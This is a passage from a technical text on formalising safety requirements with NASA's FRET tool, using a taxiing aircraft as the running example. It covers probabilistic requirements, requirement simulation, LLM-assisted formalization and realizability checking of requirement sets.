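The component has no effect on the formula, and the response is simply an expression that FRET inserts into it. The shape of the formula depends on the scope, the condition and the timing, and FRET's developers call each combination of the three a template key. The classic language had eight scopes, two options for the condition (none or "upon") and ten timings, which gives 8 × 2 × 10 = 160 templates. Adding "whenever" brought 80 more. Mavridou and colleagues count another 320 for requirements with a probability, for a total of 560. (Multiplying the options gives only 240 with a probability, so their count must include some distinction that their list of options doesn't show.)

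Nobody wrote 560 separate formulas. The algorithm starts with the timing and works outwards. For "in taxi mode whenever *o* the detector shall within 10 ticks satisfy *d*", the steps are:

1. The timing gives F≤10 *d*, meaning that *d* holds now or at one of the next ten ticks.
2. The end of the scope interval cuts this off, so that the formula says nothing about ticks after the aircraft has left taxi mode.
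3. The condition puts the result inside G(*o* → …).
4. The scope applies all of this to every interval of taxi mode. With *m* for taxi mode, the formula recognises the start of an interval by ¬*m* ∧ X *m* and the end by *m* ∧ X ¬*m*. A separate part covers an aircraft that is already in taxi mode at tick 0.

The program SALT turns the intermediate form into LTL. For the extended language, FRET's developers ran this process once for every template and stored the results, so when an engineer types a sentence, the tool only looks up the template and fills in the variables. The generated formulas can be long. With "immediately" as the timing, the requirement in the steps above is equivalent to G((*m* ∧ *o*) → *d*), but the algorithm produces a longer version because it has to work for every combination.

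A mistake in a template would affect every requirement that uses it. Conrad and colleagues therefore used PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove the translation correct. They proved that a trace satisfies a FRETish requirement, under their definition of its meaning, exactly when the generated past-time formula is true at the end of the trace. They combined lemmas for the individual timings and scopes instead of writing 160 separate proofs. They also compared their definition of the language with FRET's existing one on 10,000 generated test cases.

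The work revealed two errors in the published description of the algorithm, though the tool itself was correct in both cases. One error was in the formula for the first time a mode begins, which omitted the case where the mode is already active at tick 0.

The proof covers past-time formulas on finite traces. FRET's developers had checked only that the future-time formulas agree with the past-time ones on finite traces of a set length. The proof also predates "whenever" and the probability field.

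### Adding a probability

LTL cannot express probabilities, so FRET translates probabilistic requirements into PCTL* (Probabilistic Computation Tree Logic Star), whose central operator is P. The formula P≥0.9[*ψ*] is true in a state if the system's future from that state satisfies *ψ* with a probability of at least 0.9. To evaluate the formula, engineers need a probabilistic model, typically a *discrete-time Markov chain*, which consists of a set of states and the probability of each transition between them in a single tick.

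Without its scope, the detector requirement at the start of this section becomes

P≥1[G(*o* → P≥0.9[F≤10 *d*])].

The outer operator means that the part in brackets holds with probability 1. The inner one means that in every state with an obstacle, the detector must have at least a 90% chance of reporting it within ten ticks. This bound applies to each state rather than to the average. Suppose 90% of the obstacles are adults, whom the detector reports in time with probability 0.99, and 10% are children, whom it reports in time with probability 0.7. The average is 96%, but whether the formula is true depends on which distinctions the modelers chose to make. It is false if the model has separate states for adults and children, and true if the model has just one kind of pedestrian.

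Mavridou and colleagues considered three positions for the probability in the sentence. Placing it at the beginning applies it to the whole requirement and gives P≥0.9[G(*o* → F≤10 *d*)]. If obstacles appear in only 5% of runs, a detector that never reports anything meets the requirement in the other 95% and so satisfies the formula. On a busy airfield, the same formula is far too strict. If a run contains 100 obstacles, a detector that reports each one with probability 0.99, independently of the others, reports them all in only about 37% of runs.

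If the probability were placed directly before the response, it would apply to *d* alone. In any particular state *d* is either true or false, so its probability would be 1 or 0, and a bound of 0.9 would have no effect. The developers placed the probability just before the timing, where the bound applies to a timely response once the condition has triggered. A useless detector therefore can't satisfy the requirement just because obstacles are rare, although a model in which no obstacle ever appears still satisfies the formula. The bound also has no effect in this position if the timing is "immediately", because "with probability >= 0.9 immediately" means the same as plain "immediately". An engineer who wants the 0.9 to have an effect must use a timing that extends at least one tick ahead.

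If a requirement has neither scope nor condition, the probability applies to the whole requirement. With a limit of 3 metres, the TaxiNet requirement to stay near the centreline 95% of the time can then become P≥0.95[G(|*y*| ≤ 3)], which means that a run must have at least a 95% probability of staying within the limit throughout. If the 95% instead refers to time steps, the formula needs an operator for the long-run proportion of time, and the usual one is not part of PCTL*. FRETish also has no field for statistical confidence or the number of test repetitions, which several of the requirement patterns collected from AI projects include.

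Mavridou and colleagues proved that their algorithm always finishes and returns a grammatically correct PCTL* formula. A grammatically correct formula can still have the wrong meaning, so they tested the meaning separately. Their program generated more than 7,000 small random Markov chains, or about a dozen per template. A separate program, the *oracle*, listed all paths through each chain and determined whether the requirement was true. The program PRISM then evaluated the generated PCTL* formula on the same chain, and the developers investigated every disagreement between the two results.

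These tests caught an error that is hard to see by reading. One setting in SALT imposed a requirement only if the mode eventually ended, so a system that stayed in the mode forever could do anything. The developers needed a setting that applies the requirement whether or not the mode ends.

According to its published description, the oracle compares the required probability with the probability of each successful path separately, whereas P adds up the probabilities of all successful paths. If a response can come about in two ways, each with probability 0.5, the total is 1, but neither path alone reaches a required probability of 0.9. The description presumably omits a step, since PRISM's results would otherwise have differed from the oracle's on many "eventually" requirements.

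### How many real requirements fit

To find out how much the extended language covers, Mavridou and colleagues collected 391 requirements, nearly all of them probabilistic, and expressed 334 of them, or 85%:

| Where the requirements came from | Collected | Expressed |
|---|---|---|
| A 2008 survey of industrial requirements, mainly from transport and defence | 133 | 108 |
| Papers that cite the survey | 199 | 175 |
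| A public collection of probabilistic models | 38 | 30 |
| An aviation case study with the company RTX | 21 | 21 |

Of the 57 that didn't fit, 46 needed a kind of time limit that FRETish lacks. For example, one requires the probability of a queueing network filling up between 0.5 and 2 time units from now to be below 0.1, but FRETish can only express a window that starts now. Three more needed nested temporal operators. (The paper's summary attributes 44 cases to these temporal limits, but its itemised counts add up to 49.) The other eight needed one probability inside another in a way that FRETish doesn't support. The 85% applies only to requirements that PCTL* can express, because the researchers left out properties that need another logic, such as those about expected costs.

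The RTX case study is closest to the taxiing aircraft. It concerns a perception system for autonomous taxiing, take-off and landing, in which conventional sensors and neural networks each estimate the same quantity and a selection component combines the estimates. Some of the networks have a detector that flags inputs that look unlike the training data. All 21 requirements could be written in the structured English, 19 of them with probabilities. The researchers helped to write these requirements, so this result is less impressive than it would be for requirements they had never seen. They and the company spent about 30 hours in discussions to confirm that the formulas had the intended meaning.

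Formalising a requirement means settling its numbers. One of the English requirements specifies that a runway incursion be detected with a probability "greater than 0.99%", which is less than one in a hundred, and the FRETish version has 0.9999. Another requires the system to be accurate under ideal conditions, which became "q_hat = q", meaning that the estimate exactly equals the true value. That may work in a model with a few discrete values, but for a network that outputs a position in metres, the requirement would need a tolerance, such as the 1 metre derived earlier for the centreline.

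The 334 requirements used only 43 of the 560 templates, and five templates covered 70% of the requirements. Only 14 requirements had a scope, and half of those came from RTX, whose engineers found the low number surprising because modes are common in control software. The ventilator requirements in *Adventures in FRET and Specification* support their view, since 72 of the 121 that the researchers formalised have a scope. The research literature is probably a poor guide to how often engineers need modes. RTX's engineers also warned that novices need more than intuition to understand conditions and modes.

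### What FRETish cannot express

FRETish allows one timing per requirement, so engineers can't freely nest temporal operators. Suppose that after an obstacle appears (*o*), the aircraft must eventually stop (*s*) and at some time after that call the tower (*r*). This requirement, G(*o* → F(*s* ∧ F *r*)), can't be written in FRETish. Splitting it into "whenever *o* … eventually *s*" and "whenever *s* … eventually *r*" gives a stronger requirement, because the aircraft must then call the tower after every stop, even stops unrelated to obstacles.

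Built-in expressions about time offer a limited way around this. According to NASA's slides, conditions and responses may contain a few of them, such as persisted(*n*, *p*), which means that *p* has been true for the last *n* ticks, and persists(*n*, *p*), which means that *p* stays true for the next *n*. "Brake within 3 ticks and keep braking for 10" can therefore be written with "within 3 ticks" as the timing and persists(10, *b*) as the response, where *b* stands for braking.

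Mode changes are also awkward to express. NASA's autopilot examples include a change from the nominal state to a manoeuvre state when the sensor data are bad. FRETish can restrict a requirement to the nominal mode, but *Adventures in FRET and Specification* notes that the language has no built-in way to say that the system enters another mode. Engineers have to add a variable for the current mode and refer to it in the requirement.

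Formalizing the engine controller's requirements revealed more gaps. Farrell and colleagues met regularly with an aerospace company over ten months to turn the controller's 14 English requirements into 42 in FRETish. They defined "sensor faults" as readings that are missing or differ from their nominal value by more than a set amount. The discussions also produced a condition missing from the English text, on the difference between the reference and observed values. The company's engineers said that the tool "forces you to think about the actual meaning" of a requirement.

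The engine has four relevant sensors, but FRETish can't express "for every sensor". The team instead wrote sensorValue(S) and relied on readers to understand that S stands for each of the four.

Values that change cause another problem. Several of the detailed requirements include an observed thrust of V1 in the condition and V2 in the response. The team meant that the thrust changes from V1 to V2. But an "until" requirement demands the response from the tick of the trigger onwards, so if the thrust is V1 at that tick, the formula requires it to be V2 at the same tick. The requirements had this problem even though they were grammatically correct and the company had checked them for errors. Farrell and colleagues suggest that FRETish should mark such updates explicitly.

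### Other requirement languages

Engineers can state R1 in many notations. Differences between the notations appear once a requirement includes a deadline, a probability or a statement about a whole class of objects.

| Language | Form of a requirement | How it handles time | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRETish | Up to seven fields in a fixed order | Eight scopes and ten timings | Yes |
| EARS | Five sentence templates | Separate templates for events and for continuing states | No |
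| SpeAR | Formal patterns that read like English | Past-time LTL | No |
| ASSERT | A value for an attribute, under a condition | The condition may refer to time | No |
| Simulink Requirements Table | A table row with a precondition and a postcondition or action | How long the precondition must have held | No |

EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax) is the easiest to adopt because it only regulates how people write. It uses "when" for events, as in "When an obstacle appears, the controller shall brake", and "while" for states, as in "While an obstacle is ahead, the controller shall brake". FRETish borrowed ideas from EARS, and its corresponding keywords are "upon" and "whenever". The rest of an EARS sentence is ordinary English, so a program can't analyse it without further rules.

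ASSERT, a proprietary General Electric tool, starts with a formal description of the domain, including its kinds of objects and their attributes. Farrell and colleagues similarly wanted FRET to let engineers declare variable types once for all requirements. ASSERT's requirements assign values to attributes, which suits an output that must have a particular value under particular conditions. A requirement that something happen eventually, with no deadline, doesn't fit this form well.

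The Requirements Table is part of Simulink, a widely used program for modelling control systems. Its advantage is that engineers can keep the requirements next to the design model. A row can state that *b* must hold when *o* has been true for two seconds. The table has no column for a response deadline, so engineers must reformulate requirements with deadlines such as "within 10 ticks".

The alternatives to FRETish for expressing probabilities are mostly catalogues of patterns. ProProST has eight patterns and a structured English grammar. QUARTET, a catalogue for robot missions, also covers expected costs and rewards, which FRETish can't express. FRET's own developers made most of these comparisons, and they have more reason to notice what the other tools lack than what those tools do better.

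Conrad and colleagues describe how SpeAR can prove that a desired property follows from the requirements and assumptions. This advantage matters for systems with a learned component. FRET lets engineers record one requirement as the parent of another, but *Plenty to FRET About* points out that this link is purely organisational. An engineer can enter R1 as the parent of G(*o* → *d*) for the network and G(*d* → *b*) for the controller, and the link will look the same whether or not those two requirements together imply R1.

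## Simulating a requirement to see whether it means what was intended

A tool can translate a FRETish sentence correctly and still produce the wrong formula if the engineer chose the wrong sentence. Requirement simulation helps catch this mistake. The engineer draws a short trace, and the tool computes whether the requirement is true on it. The engineer sets every signal by hand, including outputs such as *b*, because the simulation involves no aircraft, controller or camera. In vehicle simulation, by contrast, a physical model computes how the aircraft moves.

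Giannakopoulou and colleagues describe FRET's simulator, which draws signals like the timing diagrams used in digital electronics and shows the requirement's value at each tick. When the user changes a signal, the tool updates that value. It computes the value by turning the trace into a small state machine and passing it to NuSMV, a program that determines whether every run of a model satisfies a formula. FRET's developers later added numerical signals and let users save traces and view several requirements at once.

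Suppose an obstacle is ahead of the taxiing aircraft at ticks 1 and 2, but the aircraft brakes only at tick 1. The table shows both readings of R1 on this trace, each written as a past-time formula and as a future-time formula. The values at tick 4 repeat forever.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *o* (obstacle) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *b* (brake) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "upon", past-time | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
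| "whenever", past-time | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "upon", future-time | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "whenever", future-time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The verdict on the whole trace is the value of the past-time formula at the last tick, or of the future-time formula at tick 0. Either way, the "upon" reading holds and the "whenever" reading fails. An engineer who wrote "upon" sees the requirement stay true while the aircraft rolls towards the obstacle, and so knows to reword it.

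The past-time rows are easier to read because the value drops to 0 at the tick of the violation and stays there. The future-time row for "upon" contains a misleading 0 at tick 2. Evaluating the formula at that tick makes it the start of the run, so the formula requires braking for an obstacle that is "already present".

### Traces that separate two readings

A trace helps an engineer to choose between two formulas Φ₁ and Φ₂ only if exactly one of them is true on it, which means that it satisfies

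(Φ₁ ∧ ¬Φ₂) ∨ (¬Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂).

Such a trace is a *distinguishing trace*. Every trace that satisfies the "whenever" reading of R1 also satisfies the "upon" reading, so a distinguishing trace must satisfy "upon" and violate "whenever". The obstacle must stay for at least two ticks, and the aircraft must brake at the first and release the brake at a later one while the obstacle is still present. An engineer who tries only obstacles that last one tick will find that the two readings always agree, and may conclude that the choice of word doesn't matter.

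Trying traces at random is inefficient. Two signals over five ticks allow 1,024 traces, and only 153 of them (15%) distinguish the two readings. It takes 19 random traces to have a 95% chance of including at least one of these. A program can instead search for a trace that satisfies the formula above. Short traces with few signals are best because a person has to judge them.

Traces with odd patterns are worth trying when a learned component supplies a signal. A parked truck doesn't vanish for a tenth of a second, but a neural network may well miss it in one image. Here the network's report *d* flickers while the obstacle stays, and the brake follows the report (the last two rows are past-time values):

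| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *o* (obstacle) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *d* (report) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *b* (brake) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Controller: *d* → *b* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R1: *o* → *b* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The controller meets its own requirement throughout, but the aircraft violates R1 from tick 2. An engineer who sees both rows together might change the controller's requirement to "whenever *d* the controller shall for 2 ticks satisfy *b*", which keeps the brake on through gaps of up to two ticks. The drawback is that the aircraft also brakes for two ticks after the last report of an obstacle.

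### Vacuous satisfaction

If *o* is 0 at every tick, R1 is true whatever the aircraft does with its brakes. This is called *vacuous satisfaction*, which means the requirement holds only because the condition that triggers it never occurs. Both readings of R1 hold on such a trace, so the trace can't help anyone choose between them.

Vacuity is easy to spot when the trigger is a single signal on the screen, but harder when it is an expression that can never be true. An engineer who means "speed > 5 & speed < 10" but swaps the two signs gets a requirement that holds on every trace. A simple precaution is to look for at least one trace on which the requirement fails. If no change to the outputs can make it fail, the condition or the scope is wrong.

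A learned component can also make a requirement vacuously true during operation. If the network never reports anything, *d* is never true, so the controller's requirement G(*d* → *b*) holds in every run, including those that end in a collision. A perfect record of meeting the requirement is therefore little evidence that the controller works unless someone has checked how often *d* was true.

Programs can check a requirement for vacuity. But *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) points out that a requirement can pass that check and still be wrong because its author misunderstood the logic.

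### How well people judge temporal formulas

Greenman and colleagues ran four rounds of experiments over two years. They used the first, with 90 students in an applied logic course, to collect good questions. The later rounds involved 57 students, 29 researchers who had met LTL before, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. Participants had three tasks, and made errors at these rates:

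| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a trace satisfies a formula | 12% | 3% | 14% |
| Translate a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Translate English into a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

(The first row is approximate. It divides the number of misconceptions that the researchers identified by the number of answers.)

Writing formulas was the hardest task, even though the formulas were short. The most common mistake was leaving out a G, so that a rule meant for the whole run applied at only one tick. Some experts also mistranslated "The Red light is on in exactly one state" as F(*r* ∧ X G ¬*r*), where *r* means that the light is on. This formula allows the light to be on in several states before it goes off for good.

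Many people misread the *until* operator, U. The formula *x* U *y* means *y* eventually holds and *x* holds until then. Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 thought the formula could be true even if *y* never held.

FRETish prevents some of these mistakes because the tool inserts the operators, but English keywords can cause others. The 57 students used a language in which X is written as "after", and some put the word between two clauses, as in ordinary English. The software accepted the result but gave it a different meaning. Some participants also took "Blue will turn on" to require a change from off to on, when the researchers meant only that Blue would be on now or later. The choice between "upon" and "whenever" depends on the same distinction.

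A second experiment produced much worse results. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested 62 people, most of whom had little familiarity with formal methods, on signal temporal logic (STL), a temporal logic for real-valued signals in continuous time. Participants saw the starting position of a capture-the-flag game on a grid and a specification for one team's robots. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could meet it.

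Participants correctly judged whether a specification was valid 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to answer "valid", so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Presenting the specification as English text or as a decision tree instead of a formula made no significant difference, although people preferred the text. The 13 participants who knew formal methods tended to score higher, but they were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

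In a follow-up also titled *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried active learning, in which people work through the material themselves. Accuracy was 65% and did not differ significantly between participants who had active learning alone, active learning with feedback, or neither.

An engineer using a simulator looks at one trace and decides whether the verdict matches the intention. None of these experiments tested quite that task. The LTL participants had to work out by hand whether a trace satisfied a formula, which the simulator does automatically, and the capture-the-flag players had to consider every possible plan. The engineer's task is probably easier, and Siu and colleagues suggest showing example runs next to a specification, but they didn't test the idea.

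The tendency to approve probably matters here too. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the LTL data and found signs that people had more trouble recognising a violation than a match. Engineers should therefore also draw traces that the requirement ought to reject.

### Letting a program choose the traces

With FRET's simulator, the engineer has to think of a useful trace. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Requirements Formalization*, present ARTEMIS, a program that starts from an ordinary English requirement and finds the traces itself:

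1. A language model splits the sentence into parts and proposes several versions of each part in structured English, such as FRETish. For the Lockheed Martin pull-up requirement, it offers both "upon limit" and "whenever limit" for "Exceeding sensor limits".
2. The user confirms that the parts preserve the content of the original sentence and add nothing to it.
3. For each part, the program derives small formulas that leave out most of the other signals. Traces for "shall latch an autopilot pullup" contain only the pull-up signal.
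4. The program shows a trace that about half of the candidates allow. The user accepts or rejects it, and the program discards every candidate that disagrees with the answer. This repeats until no trace can separate the remaining candidates.

The pull-up part has nine candidates, and three traces are enough to choose one. Comparing candidates in pairs, as the earlier tool LTLTalk does, could take eight traces. The number of traces generally grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, unless the candidates have so little in common that no trace divides them evenly.

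Mendoza and colleagues tested the translation step on 218 real requirements with two language models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1. A method succeeded on a requirement if at least one of its ten candidates was equivalent to a formula that experts considered plausible. The table gives the success rate of ARTEMIS divided by that of the best rival method:

| Test set | Requirements | Gemini | GPT |
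|---|---|---|---|
| Lung ventilator | 121 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Robots in the nuclear industry | 46 | 1.57 | 1.73 |
| Lockheed Martin autopilot | 15 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| DeepSTL (driving, robotics, electronics) | 14 | 1.08 | 1.0 |
| Thales indoor positioning | 22 | 1.33 | 2.83 |

The competing methods, including nl2spec and SynthTL, have the model write temporal logic. One of them gave the model every formula template behind the structured English, so ARTEMIS's advantage seems to come from the English wording and not just from having fewer options. However, every requirement in the test sets had a structured English version, which favours ARTEMIS.

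Translation still fails often, which the ratios don't show. On 101 requirements that SynthTL can't break down at all, ARTEMIS succeeded on 61% with Gemini and 27% with GPT. Even when Gemini could generate up to 1,000 candidate formulas per requirement, 14% of all requirements had no plausible one. Newer models would probably do better. The measure of success was also generous, because the experts accepted as many as 64 different formulas for a single ventilator requirement. Ordinary requirements are ambiguous enough that someone has to choose among the readings even when the model makes no mistakes.

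ARTEMIS needed at most 11 traces per requirement for the choosing step, compared with 93 for LTLTalk. On average, it reduced the number of traces by a factor of 1.74. The traces averaged about three ticks and three signals and took an average of 19 seconds to generate, though the slowest case took 40 minutes.

These figures describe an ideal user, because a program rather than a person answered each question according to an expert's formula. The researchers also added expert formulas to the candidates, so a plausible answer was always available. Without one, the user's answers would eliminate every candidate or leave a wrong one that matched them on the traces shown.

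A single mistaken answer also permanently discards the correct formula. If people misjudged 11% of the traces, the overall error rate in the LTL experiments, and their mistakes were independent, they would judge 11 traces in a row correctly only 28% of the time. Judging a trace against an English phrase may be easier than judging it against a formula, but a tool for safety-critical work should probably repeat some questions to catch mistakes.

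*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a program that finds a formula without starting from an English sentence. It considers up to 5.1 million small formulas and asks the user to label traces until all the remaining formulas are equivalent. For a robot that must deliver each object before picking up the next, it found the formula after 20 traces, or 16 when the user also gave a hint in words. Across 36 target formulas, it needed fewer than seven traces on average beyond an initial ten. A program again played the user, and the researchers told the learner the size of the formula to within one symbol. The method also asks fewer questions by showing only traces that can occur in a given environment, but it then can't distinguish formulas that differ only on impossible traces.

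### What simulation leaves out

Simulation covers only the traces that someone or some program selects. According to Roy and Huang, if a formula gives the right verdict on *P* traces drawn at random from some source, then with confidence 1 − *δ* it is wrong on at most a fraction ln(1/*δ*)/*P* of the traces from that source. For 100 traces and 95% confidence, the bound is 3%. That may be good enough for common situations, but an unusual combination of inputs can easily fall within that 3%, and a formula that is wrong only there may still cause an accident.

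A simulated trace also ends, even though the aircraft keeps running. If *b* has not occurred by the last tick, the verdict on "eventually *b*" depends on whether the simulator treats that tick as the end of the run. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic (LTL)* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) extends the earlier studies to both conventions. Engineers need to know which convention their simulator uses before they trust its verdict on an open-ended requirement.

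Simulation also can't reveal a missing requirement, because it shows only the signals that existing requirements mention. R1 mentions only *o* and *b*, so none of its traces will show ice on the taxiway.

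## Checking whether any implementation could meet the requirements

A set of requirements is *realizable* if some implementation could set its outputs one time step at a time, forever, without violating any requirement, whatever allowed inputs it receives from the environment. In a simulation, by contrast, the engineer draws both the inputs and the outputs. Checking realizability requires only the formulas and a label marking each variable as an input or an output, so engineers can do it before anyone has designed the component.

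### A game against the environment

Realizability can be understood as a game between the environment and the component. At each tick, the environment chooses the inputs, then the component chooses the outputs. The component loses if no choice of outputs would satisfy all the requirements, and wins if it can keep playing forever. (A requirement that something eventually happen, with no deadline, needs an extra winning condition, because otherwise a component could postpone the event forever and still win.) The requirements are realizable if the component has a *strategy*, a rule for choosing outputs from the inputs so far, that wins against every sequence of allowed inputs. An implementation is such a strategy in the form of a program or a circuit.

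On the taxiway, the environment sets *o* (an obstacle is ahead) and *c* (the tower clears the aircraft), and the controller sets *b* (it brakes). If *o* and *c* are both true, R1 requires braking and R2 forbids it. The environment can make *o* and *c* true at the first tick, and no controller can then satisfy R1 and R2, so the two requirements are unrealizable.

An assumption limits what the environment can do. For example, G ¬(*o* ∧ *c*) rules out a clearance while an obstacle is ahead, so the controller can meet the requirements by braking exactly when it detects an obstacle. If the environment breaks an assumption, the requirements no longer restrict what the component does from then on.

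In this game, the controller receives the inputs of each tick before it chooses its outputs, so an engineer whose controller needs a tick to react should write "at the next timepoint" rather than "immediately". The game also assumes that the controller can observe every input in its requirements, which isn't true of a controller that depends on a neural network to detect the obstacle.

### Why consistency is not enough

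Two weaker properties are easy to confuse with realizability. Requirements are *consistent* if at least one trace satisfies all of them. A stronger property is that every complete input sequence has some output sequence that satisfies the requirements. Even this doesn't guarantee realizability, because a component must choose each output before it sees later inputs.

| Question | R1 and R2, no assumption | G(*b* ↔ X *o*) |
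|---|---|---|
| Do the requirements hold together on some trace? | Yes | Yes |
| Does every complete input sequence have outputs that satisfy them? | No | Yes |
| Can a component choose each output knowing only the inputs so far? | No | No |

R1 and R2 are consistent because some traces satisfy both, such as one in which the obstacle and the clearance never coincide and the aircraft brakes exactly when an obstacle is ahead. The formula G(*b* ↔ X *o*) requires the aircraft to brake exactly when an obstacle will be ahead one tick later. If the whole input sequence were known in advance, shifting the row for *o* one place to the left would give a valid row for *b*. But the controller must set *b* at tick 0 before it receives *o* at tick 1, and the environment can then produce the opposite value, so the formula is unrealizable. The reverse formula, G(*o* ↔ X *b*), is realizable because it only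 requires the aircraft to react one tick late.

Realizability requires the component to answer each input before the next one arrives. With *i* for inputs and *s* for answers, this is written ∀*i*₁ ∃*s*₁ ∀*i*₂ ∃*s*₂ …. Having a good answer to every complete input sequence is a weaker condition, written ∀*i*₁ ∀*i*₂ … ∃*s*₁ ∃*s*₂ …, because each answer can depend on later inputs.

*Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (Gacek, Katis and colleagues, 2015) describes a graduate class in which a consistency check missed requirements that could not be implemented. Six teams of four students specified the software of a microwave oven as two components, and used the component requirements to prove three safety requirements on the whole oven. Every team completed the proofs, but only one had written component requirements that could be implemented. One team required the remaining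 cooking time to fall while the oven is cooking, and to stay the same while the keypad is enabled and nobody presses a button. Both conditions could be true at once, so no implementation could always meet both requirements. The consistency check in AGREE, the tool the students used, found no fault because the requirements can hold together while the oven is off.

The proofs were valid but useless, because they showed that the oven is safe if its components meet requirements that no component could meet. Gacek and colleagues warn that trying to complete such a proof can lead engineers to change component requirements until nobody can implement them.

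Professionals make the same mistake. A NASA flight control system with four redundant computers includes a component that sets the strength, or gain, of the signals to the actuators. One of the component's 17 requirements sets the gain to 1 if the local data link has failed, and another sets it to 0 if the data link reports that the component itself has failed. Neither the engineers who drafted these requirements nor those who formalized them noticed that both conditions can hold at once. The realizability check found the conflict within a second. *Machine-Checked Proofs For Realizability Checking Algorithms* (2015) reports that the unrealizable results in these case studies eventually forced a total revision of each system's formalized requirements, which delayed development.

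### Computing the viable states

A program can't try every strategy, so it works out which situations the component can survive. A *state* records the component's outputs and anything it must remember, such as how long it still has to brake. A state is *viable* if, for every allowed input, some permitted next state is also viable:

Viable(*s*) = ∀*i*. Allowed(*s*, *i*) → ∃*s*′. (Permitted(*s*, *i*, *s*′) ∧ Viable(*s*′))

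Gacek and colleagues proved that a set of requirements is realizable exactly when some permitted initial state is viable. The definition refers to itself, so the program approaches the answer from above:

1. It starts by treating every state as viable.
2. It removes each state in which some allowed input has no permitted next state among those that remain.
3. It repeats step 2 until nothing changes.

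The remaining states form the largest set that satisfies the equation, called its *greatest fixpoint*. If the number of states is finite, the program must stop, because every round before the last removes at least one state.

Suppose an engineer keeps R2 and the assumption that *o* and *c* are never true together, but strengthens R1 so that braking lasts for two more ticks after each tick with an obstacle, as in the remedy for flickering reports. The controller now has to remember *k*, the number of ticks of braking it still owes. At the start *k* is 0. The table shows what it must do for each input and the value of *k* afterwards:

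| *k* | No obstacle, no clearance | Obstacle | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Free to choose; *k* stays 0 | Brake; *k* becomes 2 | Release; *k* stays 0 |
| 1 | Brake; *k* becomes 0 | Brake; *k* becomes 2 | Stuck |
| 2 | Brake; *k* becomes 1 | Brake; *k* stays 2 | Stuck |

The program starts with {0, 1, 2}. In the first round it removes 1 and 2, because a clearance leaves the controller stuck there, and {0} remains. In the second round it removes 0 as well, because an obstacle forces the controller from 0 to 2, which is no longer in the set. The set is now empty, so the requirements are unrealizable.

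The rounds also show how the environment wins. It plays *o* at tick 0 and *c* at tick 1, when the strengthened R1 still requires braking and R2 prohibits it. This satisfies the assumption because the obstacle and the clearance come at different ticks. In general, the environment can win within *n* moves from any state that the program removes in round *n*. With the original R1, the controller never has an outstanding obligation to brake, so the program removes nothing and the requirements are realizable.

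### What the check costs

For requirements in unrestricted LTL, the program must first translate the formulas into an automaton whose states record which obligations the component has yet to meet, as *k* does, and this automaton can be enormous. Pnueli and Rosner showed in 1989 that deciding whether an LTL formula is realizable is 2-EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the time can grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where *n* is the length of the formula. That expression is about 4 billion for *n* = 5 and about 18 billion billion for *n* = 6.

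Engineers can avoid this by restricting the formulas to the *GR(1)* fragment of LTL (General Reactivity of Rank 1), which allows statements about the initial state, about each tick and the next, and about what happens infinitely often. Each statement can be an assumption or a guarantee. For instance, GF ¬*o* → GF ¬*b* means that if the way ahead is clear infinitely often, the aircraft releases its brakes infinitely often. The assumption is needed because under R1 the aircraft could never move if an obstacle stayed forever.

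For GR(1), the time needed for this check grows only polynomially with the number of states. But that number doubles with every true-or-false variable, so 20 variables give about a million states. The engineer can express deadlines in GR(1) by adding counters like *k*.

FRET instead checks past-time formulas, which need little memory. The formula O *o* is true now if *o* is true now or if O *o* was true one tick ago, so the program has to remember only one bit for this operator. Time limits need only counters. But this approach doesn't cover an "eventually" with no deadline and no mode whose end would serve as one. FRET assumes "eventually" when a requirement has no timing, so engineers should look for missing timings before running the check.

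### Integers and real numbers

Speeds, distances and angles can take infinitely many values, so the program can't list every state. Instead, it describes each set of states with a formula.

Suppose an aircraft must stay within 3 metres of the centreline. At each tick, a gust moves it sideways by up to 1 metre, and the controller, which can measure the gust, steers back by up to half a metre. The aircraft can stay within the limit at the next tick if, for every gust, some correction keeps it within 3 metres. This is true exactly when |*y*| ≤ 2.5, where *y* is the aircraft's current offset from the centreline. This simplification, called *quantifier elimination*, replaces "for every gust there is a correction" with a condition on *y* alone.

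In the next round, the aircraft must end up within 2.5 metres, which gives |*y*| ≤ 2. The limit shrinks by half a metre each round until the seventh, when no offset qualifies. The requirement is therefore unrealizable, even though an aircraft that starts on the centreline would be safe for six ticks. If the controller could steer back by a full metre, the first round would give |*y*| ≤ 3, the second would change nothing, and the requirement would be realizable.

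On other examples, the program never finishes. Gacek and colleagues consider an integer that must decrease by one at every tick and never fall below zero, with the component free to choose the starting value. No component can do this forever, but the program never reaches the empty set. After *n* rounds it has excluded only the values below *n*, because any value of *n* or more can be reduced *n* times without going below zero.

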